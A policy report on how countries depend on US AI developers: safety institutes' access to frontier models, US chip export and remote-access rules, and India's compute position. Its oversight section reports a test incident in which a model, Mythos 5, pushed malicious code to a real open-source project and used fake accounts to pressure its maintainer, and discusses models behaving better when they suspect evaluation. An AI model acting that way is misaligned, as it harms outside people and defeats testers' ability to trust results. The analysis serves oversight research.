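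ENISA's access is also of limited use for oversight, because the agency advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. It can use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in European software and learn what attackers with a similar model could do. If ENISA found that the model itself behaved dangerously, it would have to rely on Anthropic to act or pass the matter to the AI Office.

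### Less knowledge of the model

A government knows less about a model than its developer does, and testing only partly makes up the difference. AISI's July incident shows what an outside test can reveal and how hard the results are to interpret.

AISI was running an exercise in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what an attacker could do with them. Some of the models went beyond the simulation. Ticong counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

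In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and no longer enables internet access by default.

AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. The July incident supports this advice, since the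 model was wrong about what was real.

Good behaviour in a test can be misleading too. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the October investigations, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

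A later AISI result makes the second explanation harder to rule out. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that behaves better in apparent tests could be much more harmful in use than its test results suggest. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the tasks it classifies as likely tests and in 30% of all other tasks. If it classifies 96% of test tasks this way, testers will measure a harmful rate of about 2% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%). If it classifies only 10% of customers' ordinary tasks this way, its harmful rate in use will be about 27%. A second model that behaved harmfully in 2% of tasks, however it classified them, would get about the same test result.

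The testers could separately analyse the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but there would be only about 40 of these in 1,000, and they might differ from the rest in other ways. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use. A model can consider that a task might be a test without believing it is one, and a cautious model could raise the possibility and then behave as it otherwise would.

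For its own, stricter measure, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Without that estimate, British officials and customers cannot tell how far to discount a good test result.

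Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need "white-box" access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's internal workings as it runs. They could then try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether it acts differently. An API does not offer this access, and a foreign institute can get it only if the developer grants it or the law requires it.

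Even thorough tests before release miss some problems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic noticed the model's most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring its own staff's use of it. The institute wants oversight to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident response. That would make foreign governments more reliant on developers, who hold the records of how people use their models. Monitoring may also become harder for everyone. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

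Countries with smaller safety institutes, such as India, have even less information about these models. They benefit from AISI's work mainly through what it publishes, so when AISI loses access to a model, they lose information about it too.

### Less power to require changes

AISI can persuade developers to fix flaws, and its findings have led Anthropic to change its defences. But it cannot delay a launch or order a repair, so its findings are of limited use to the government if a developer refuses to act. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent testing.

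AISI might lose some of its present advantages if testing became compulsory. Laboratories have shown it unreleased models and security details partly because it does not punish them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so developers also gain from its testing. But the voluntary arrangement works only while it serves the developer's interest and the White House allows it.

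The EU can order changes, but in practice its power covers only its own market. If the AI Office told Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard in Fable 5, Anthropic could make the change for everyone, make it only for European users, or stop selling the model in Europe. Withdrawal would protect Europeans from some risks, but it would also deprive their companies of the model, as the June order did. Leaving a large market is expensive for a developer, so the EU has more influence than Britain or India would have alone.

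The United States could also tell a developer to keep a model from foreign governments while the AI Office demanded access. The White House's September request concerned Britain, which has no law requiring developers to give it access. A similar request about the EU would force the company to choose between being fined in Europe and angering its own government. After what happened to Anthropic in June, many companies would probably risk the fine.

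### One flaw in many countries

When banks, hospitals and ministries in many countries use the same few models, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance company IO, said in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that the market is "very concentrated" and that businesses have rarely tested how they would cope without these models. He was speaking about losing access, but a hidden error in a shared model could also affect many organisations and might go unnoticed for longer.

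Buying from several developers works well as a protection only if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

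Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures. This weakens the protection a company gets from using ChatGPT to check Claude, because frontier models are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a bank puts each question to two models, each of which is wrong 10% of the time, and sends an answer automatically only if both agree. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three possible wrong answers, they would agree on a wrong answer in about 0.3% of cases. If half of each model's errors fell on the same questions, and the models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the figure would be 3%, about nine times higher. The overlap of one half is invented, but the example shows why the bank would need to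 measure shared errors before trusting the second model as a check.

The AISI investigation offers newer evidence than the tests using multiple-choice questions and CVs, and it comes closer to the case of an agent working alone on a computer network. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problems they had seen in Mythos 5 in other developers' models too, though less prominently. This matters because companies often use one frontier model to monitor another, and a monitor that accepts the same bad excuse for an attack may let the attack through.

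### Would many national models be safer?

Defenders of relying on a few American developers can reply that a few well-tested American models are safer than dozens of weaker national ones. Because good testers are scarce, AISI could not examine 40 national models as closely as it examines the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few small developers could afford Anthropic's layers of safeguards. When Anthropic improves a classifier, the change can protect users in every country within days.

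AISI's results partly support this. The time its testers needed to find a universal way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Yet they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The leading models are also the most useful to attackers, so a failure of their safeguards can do more damage than a weaker model's would.

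National models might also add less variety than their number suggests. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. A model adapted from another can inherit its faults. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even separately built models would share more errors as they became more accurate.

The reply is therefore a fairly strong argument against building a national model merely for safety, but a much weaker defence of relying on American testing alone. It depends on the models being well tested, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed how easily one of the most capable testers could be shut out. Chatham House also argues that withholding models from allied institutes just before release does nothing to slow development and leaves the United States no better prepared for a global crisis. For most countries, spending money on testers and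 a tried fallback would probably improve safety more than building a national model weaker than Claude.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Two international initiatives could make access to American models less dependent on goodwill. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

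The alerts could be the more useful part of the Call. If a British test found a flaw that several developers' models shared, a prompt warning would help governments that had no access to any of those models. The promise of testing adds little to what AISI already had, because a company can decide that testing is not appropriate. The Call also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor Google signed it. It would not have prevented the White House's request in September.

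In October, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government would push for tougher security measures and international regulation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

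The US government matters most to AISI's access, and the Compact could bind it, at least politically, because the United States belongs to the G20. Its membership also means that American objections could weaken the Compact or prevent its adoption. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Until those principles or a bill exist, AISI will still need permission to test models.

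The term "independent checks" is vague enough to include checks by a company that the developer hires. It would be more useful to countries that rely on American models if the Compact specified how long before release testers must receive a model and what level of access they must have. The Compact could also commit governments not to ask developers to withhold models from one another's safety institutes.

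## Chip exports after the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule on data centres

A government that does not want to depend on American models can train its own or host an open-weight one, but it will probably need American chips for either. Since announcing the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Trump administration has tried to sell more of these chips abroad while making it harder for Chinese companies to use them through other countries. In November 2026, it began to require licences for advanced chips going to five countries that are not under a US arms embargo. It also began to require licences for data centres in any country if they rent enough computing power to Chinese companies.

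### How controls on China reach other countries

US chip controls on China can fail through diversion. A company in a country without controls buys chips legally, and someone then ships them to China. The second shipment is illegal without a licence, but BIS cannot easily track a server after delivery.

A Chinese company can also use chips over the internet without importing them. BIS had held in advisory opinions since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Renting was therefore usually legal until November 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, which held the data for training a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

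Since November 2023, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or for any of its subsidiaries, wherever they operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the end of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this requirement. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that it still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia servers but could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

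These rules apply to a Malaysian buyer even if the chips come from Taiwan and never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including nearly all advanced AI chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Under the programme, groups of companies propose complete packages of American AI for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The Commerce Department selects packages, which can then receive government help such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support. Selected packages must still comply with export controls.

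A country with few data centres and engineers could get a working service this way much sooner than by assembling one itself. But it would rely on American suppliers for every layer. If Commerce cut off the package's model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, the buyer would still have the chips but would need another model to run on them and staff who could install it.

The administration does not regard selling chips abroad and restricting their export as contradictory. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. In practice, the two policies conflict when a foreign company wants to buy American chips without an American company owning or running them.

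### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The administration also relaxed one of its controls on China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to send Nvidia's H200 chips there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

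The exporter has to show that:

- the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- its shipments of that chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer will check its own customers and keep barred users from reaching the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States, although it may test only a sample.

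The exporter must also list any remote users who are based in, or whose parent company is based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS was asking about remote users of chips ten months before it applied the question to data centres worldwide.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, which gave it another reason to rent chips in Malaysia rather than buy them there.

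### Which data centres the November rule covers

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

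The November 2026 rule covers data centres "wherever located". A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Press coverage differed on which data centres were affected. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described restrictions on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

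A data centre in Sweden could therefore need a licence to serve the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would probably count as Chinese here, as it would have under the Diffusion Rule. But the control applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so a data centre in Virginia whose chips never leave the United States appears to fall outside it, even if it rents them to a Chinese company.

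The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, at about 2.9 million TPP per rack. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much every year without a licence.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could try to stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work badly for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. At 40% of their peak speed, 700 H100s would need more than eleven years to complete 10^26 operations, which was the Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed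 models. Running a finished model is much easier to split between sites, since each can answer different users' requests. The rule therefore probably limits training more than everyday use, although BIS wants to restrict both.

BIS based the new licence requirement on the chip's intended use, a kind of control it already had, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Its regulations also treat a change in an item's use or user as a transfer that can need a licence. An operator that starts renting to a Chinese company a year after delivery may therefore need a licence even though no chip has moved. Relying on existing kinds of control let BIS act without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would give it direct power over remote access.

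The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. BIS decides on other applications case by case.

### The 90-day period

Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they were already providing a significant volume of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau when BIS published the rule and want to continue. Johnson mistakenly wrote that this 90-day period was for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

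An operator that carries on without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from buying more, which matters a great deal because operators replace their hardware every few years.

A supplier with a new order has no such grace period. Morrison Foerster notes only a 30-day exception for qualifying shipments already on their way. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The firm also warns that BIS's claims in the rule about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are contestable. An operator that relied on BIS's cloud opinions may face questions about its past customers as well as its present ones.

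### Licences for five countries

The second main control depends on where the chips go. Advanced chips now need a licence to be sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, five countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Commerce can add a country to this list after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored its older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

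Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. A Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips, while Amazon or Microsoft does not. The exemption does not cover the rule on customers, so if Microsoft's Malaysian data centre provided 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the chips would still need a licence.

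In the rule, Commerce also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, require more licences or downgrade their status under US export controls. Malaysia's government therefore has a strong reason to inspect the country's data centres, even though companies are responsible for getting licences.

### Example: operators in Malaysia and India

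Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor and an Indian company in Mumbai each order Nvidia servers containing 2,000 chips as powerful as the H100. Neither company has a foreign parent or other data centres. Exports of such chips to India did not need licences before the Diffusion Rule, and BIS did not include India among the five new countries.

| Who will use the chips | Operator in Johor | Operator in Mumbai |
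|---|---|---|
| Local banks and universities | Licence | No licence |
| Local customers, plus a Chinese company's subsidiary using 500 chips | Licence | No licence |
| Local customers, plus the same subsidiary using 1,000 chips | Licence, under both controls | Licence |
| The same subsidiary, using 1,000 chips only to recommend products to shoppers | Licence | No licence |
| A US company, as end user of all 2,000 chips | No licence, but the supplier must report the shipment | No licence |

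The supplier would normally apply for the licence, so it will ask both operators about their tenants. Whether the Mumbai order needs a licence can depend on the answers. The operator there must find out where each tenant has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is and how much computing power it will use. If a tenant resells capacity, the operator also needs to know who the tenant's customers are, because the rule covers indirect access. For example, if the operator rents 1,500 chips to a Singaporean cloud company, which passes 1,000 of them on to a laboratory in Beijing, the order needs a licence even though the operator has no contract with the laboratory.

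The Johor operator needs a licence whoever its tenants are. It still has to ask the same questions, because Chinese tenants above the threshold would also bring it under the second control. If it got a licence for a data centre serving Malaysian banks and then leased half the centre to a Chinese company, it would need permission for the new use.

BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. This is broader than the licence test, which is based on the company's headquarters and ultimate parent. If a Chinese investor owns 20% of an Indian tenant, the tenant would not normally count as Chinese under the licence test, but the data centre operator should know about the stake and whether it gives the investor control.

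An operator cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. But an honest check can still fail, since a tenant could hide its owner behind several companies, or claim to run a shopping recommender while training a language model. The same chips can do both, and a cloud operator usually has good reasons not to inspect its customers' data.

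The Bengaluru firm from the earlier example could still rent chips in Singapore to run a downloaded model, because it is an Indian company. But its Singaporean supplier would need a licence to buy more chips, so capacity there could become scarcer or more expensive.

### How strong is the evidence of diversion?

Smugglers bring AI chips into China, but estimates of how many vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

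The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson relayed reports that one of its former executives had helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips might have gone to China. Even if these reports are true, the $12 billion is the value of the deals and does not measure how much was diverted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

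The rule came out days after Huang resigned over reports that included his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. He returned to his post a week later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials had long planned a rule on remote access, and a case of suspected smuggling cannot by itself justify restricting rentals that were legal.

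BIS argued for restricting rentals because Chinese companies could use the chips for advanced models that could help them or their government develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. These companies could not lawfully buy chips better than the H200, but they could rent them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step towards closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

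There are few public figures on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, partly because operators did not have to report legal rentals. Licence applications should give BIS better information. BIS could then raise the threshold if most of the customers it covered turned out to be harmless.

### The cost to the five countries

Malaysia has the most to lose from the November 2026 rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government responded that data centres in Malaysia must comply with the US rules. Singapore was reviewing the rule a day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

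Much of the $100 billion investment comes from American companies, which the five-country rule exempts, and BIS may grant most of the licences that other companies need, so the total is not an estimate of the damage. The burden will fall mainly on local operators and those from countries such as Japan. A Malaysian company whose building is ready must still pay interest and wages while it waits for chips, and its customers may prefer an American competitor that can promise a delivery date.

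The restriction on large Chinese customers seems reasonably well targeted, since it leaves most other rentals alone. The five-country requirement is harder to defend because it delays a server for a Brazilian hospital as well as one for a Chinese laboratory, and Megaspeed's suspected conduct in Singapore is not evidence about buyers in Brazil. BIS could reduce these delays by extending the American companies' exemption to any operator that accepted the same reporting and regular inspections.

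BIS's January decision also weakens the case for strict controls elsewhere. If BIS approves large sales of H200s to China, stopping a Chinese company from renting 1,000 of them in Mumbai achieves little. The rule makes more sense for newer chips, which are still much harder for Chinese companies to obtain.

### How a chip control becomes a model control

Suppose a Malaysian university wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters (its numerical weights). It plans to use 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Malay, English and other text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 4.2 × 10^24 operations in total. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips would need about four months.

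The university needs a licence for its 1,000 chips, and a refusal would have the same effect as a ban on training the model. BIS has no rule against the model itself, which would use less than a twentieth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS also deleted the export category for model weights when it formally rescinded that rule in November 2026. An Indian university with the same plan could order its chips without a licence.

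The university could instead rent an American company's data centre in Malaysia. It would not need the chip licence, but it would depend on the company's contract and prices. Renting would defeat part of the purpose for a government that wanted its own model in order to rely less on American suppliers.

Hosting an existing model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A ministry might need only a few servers to run a downloaded model for its own staff, but a public service with millions of users could need thousands of chips. It could need more as use grew, and a licence for the first order does not guarantee a licence for later ones.

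A country could also try to design its own chips, but the best factories are in Taiwan and depend on American technology. Chipmakers and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced designs are AI chips for data centres, which fall under the export controls, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a country that needs licences, such as Malaysia or Brazil. A Taiwanese manufacturer could therefore need American permission to deliver a new AI chip to the Malaysian company that designed it.

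The exemption for recommender systems goes further by making the legality of a rental depend on the kind of model. A Chinese retailer can rent 1,000 chips in Mumbai to predict which shoes people will buy, but the same rental needs a licence if the retailer wants to train a chatbot. The operator therefore has to know something about the models its tenants run.

These controls do not make the resulting models safer to use. BIS designed the licences to prevent the diversion of chips, and a Malaysian developer with a licence could train a model and release it without any outside test. The restrictions on Chinese laboratories could slow the development of dangerous abilities in China, but they could also slow those laboratories' open-weight models, which other countries can use when an American supplier cuts them off.

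## India's reliance on US chips, data centres and models

The November 2026 rule did not put India among its five higher-risk countries, so Indian companies can still import advanced chips for most purposes without a licence. Cloud companies are planning huge data centres in India, and the government subsidises chip rental for start-ups and researchers. But American companies will own much of the new computing power, and many Indian start-ups adapt models that others trained.

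### Imported chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. India buys them from abroad. According to a government page on Digital India, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. American companies design them, so US export law also applies.

The companies that supply chips to the government's rental scheme buy from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). They could order more from AMD if Nvidia ran short, but all five chip designers are American, so having several of them to buy from doesn't protect India against US export restrictions.

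Software ties India to Nvidia in particular. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own platform, and often have to rework their code to run it on another maker's chips. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, recommends that India pay for open-source software that works with any maker's chips. That would help Indian companies switch to AMD now and perhaps to Indian chips later. The government has promised an Indian GPU by 2029, but an opinion article in Rising Kashmir argues that the government undermines this plan by subsidising Nvidia chips without committing to buy Indian ones.

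India has under 2% of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in Basis Point Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*. With more than a billion internet subscribers, it probably relies on chips in other countries to run much of the AI that Indians use.

### The data-centre boom

India had 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in June 2026 and could have 6 gigawatts by 2029, at a cost of about $110 billion, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). These figures cover all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and banking systems.

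Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study published in October 2026, likewise projects that capacity will at least triple in three years and cites forecasts of a sixfold increase. It found that companies had committed more than $300 billion over the past year. That is nearly three times the estimated cost of reaching 6 gigawatts, so companies may be planning to build more than that, or counting costs that the estimate leaves out. Some of the plans may also never be carried out.

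Low costs are part of the attraction. Among the major data-centre hubs that Rhodium compared, only Shanghai is cheaper to build in than Mumbai. India is also adding solar power quickly, but the grid can't always carry it, so India wasted 11% of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026. Data centres also need electricity at night. A typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals.

The national government offers a 20-year tax holiday, and states add concessions on land and power. Until 2047, foreign companies can sell cloud services to customers worldwide from data centres in India without paying Indian tax on that income. If a related company runs the data centre, tax officials will accept a profit margin of 15% on its costs, according to the magazine Open. This avoids a dispute over how much of the group's profit is taxable in India.

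The Indian research institute IMPRI called the conditions perverse. By its reading, Google would get no tax holiday for a data centre it wholly owned, but would qualify if it rented space from an approved Indian operator, such as Adani or Tata, and sold its services through an Indian reseller. The provision for related companies suggests that the government expected some foreign groups to run their own data centres, so IMPRI's reading may be too strict.

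Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed a combined $80.5 billion to AI and data centres in India, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which cites ICICI Securities. That is about 75 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Indian companies are also building data centres. Yotta, for example, plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have capped India's total ordinary licensed imports at about half that number of H100s.

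### Why hosting a data centre does not give India control

A server in Mumbai is subject to Indian law. Officials can tax its owner, and in an emergency they could cut off its electricity or seize it, but none of these powers would keep an American model running on it.

The model's developer and the cloud company control the server's software over the internet, often from another country. They can end a customer's access, delete the weights or withhold the keys needed to decrypt them. If the Indian government then seized the server, it might get the hardware without a usable model. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable everywhere in June 2026, customers whose requests went to a data centre in India lost access too.

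India would have more control over chips that an Indian company owned. The table shows what would happen if the US government ordered American companies to stop serving India, which would be an extreme and unlikely step.

| Data centre in India | Who chooses the users of the chips | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| A US company owns the building and the chips | The US company | Indian customers lose the chips and the models at once |
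| A US company puts its own chips in an Indian company's building | The US company | The same, and the Indian company may lose its tenant |
| An Indian company owns both and rents the chips to Indian customers | The Indian company | Customers keep the chips and any models they have downloaded, but replacement chips become hard to get |

Contracts can also limit control. If Yotta leased all its chips to foreign companies for five years, an Indian hospital that suddenly lost access to an American model might find no spare chips to run a replacement. The government could reduce this risk by giving tax benefits only to data centres that reserve some capacity for Indian users in an emergency.

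Data localisation, which requires companies to store or process data inside the country, would not have the same effect, because an American company could still switch off the model that processed the data. It could, however, give Indian courts easier access to the data. Rhodium says India's localisation measures are partly meant to raise domestic demand for computing power, and warns that they could add friction to the country's technology partnership with the United States.

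### The IndiaAI Mission's pool of chips

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.07 billion). It lets start-ups, researchers, small businesses and public agencies rent chips at a discount. Private companies buy and run most of these chips, and the government pays part of the user's bill.

A minister told parliament that the pool had 38,231 chips in March 2026 (IANS, 2026). Outlook Respawn reported a later count of about 62,000 across the wider programme and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The official totals can include chips that companies have promised but not installed. When the total passed 34,000 in 2025, only about 17,300 had been installed, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

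In the first round of bidding, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 chips. More than three-quarters were Nvidia H100s or H200s, which are suitable for training large models, and AMD made some of the others. Even if all 38,231 chips in the March total were as powerful as an H100, the pool would have about 3% of the compute that Anthropic was using in December 2025.

Companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets a reference price. The government pays up to 40% of the price for eligible users, according to a record from India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The table shows some of the lowest bids, as reported by Business Standard and the website veda.ng, with the price after the full subsidy.

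| Chip | Lowest bid per hour | After a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Rs 323 | Rs 194 |
| AMD MI300X | Rs 168 | Rs 101 |
| Nvidia H100 | Rs 153 | Rs 92 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | Rs 57 | Rs 34 |

Officials usually quote an average price of Rs 65 an hour, about $0.67. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, compared this with $2.50 to $3 abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. If the foreign prices are for chips like the H100, that comparison overstates India's discount, because the Indian average includes much weaker chips. An H100 in India costs Rs 92 an hour, about a third of the price abroad.

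The pool had 190 approved projects in March 2026. Government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 46, early-stage start-ups 30, and academics and other researchers 27. But one company can use far more chips than dozens of small projects. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose to build an Indian model, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months. This cost Rs 247 crore. The government paid 40% and may get a stake of 1–2% in Sarvam in return. Running at 40% of peak speed over six months, those chips could complete about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, but is about a quarter of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights.

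Most of the IndiaAI chip pool was idle in early 2026. According to veda.ng, which cites the *Economic Times*, suppliers had committed 33,099 chips and the government had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

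*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) describes other obstacles. A consultant told Singh that leases last at most seven days, which is risky for a company adapting a model because the job may take longer. The head of a research company at the Indian Institute of Science complained of past breakdowns at a government supercomputer and said that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

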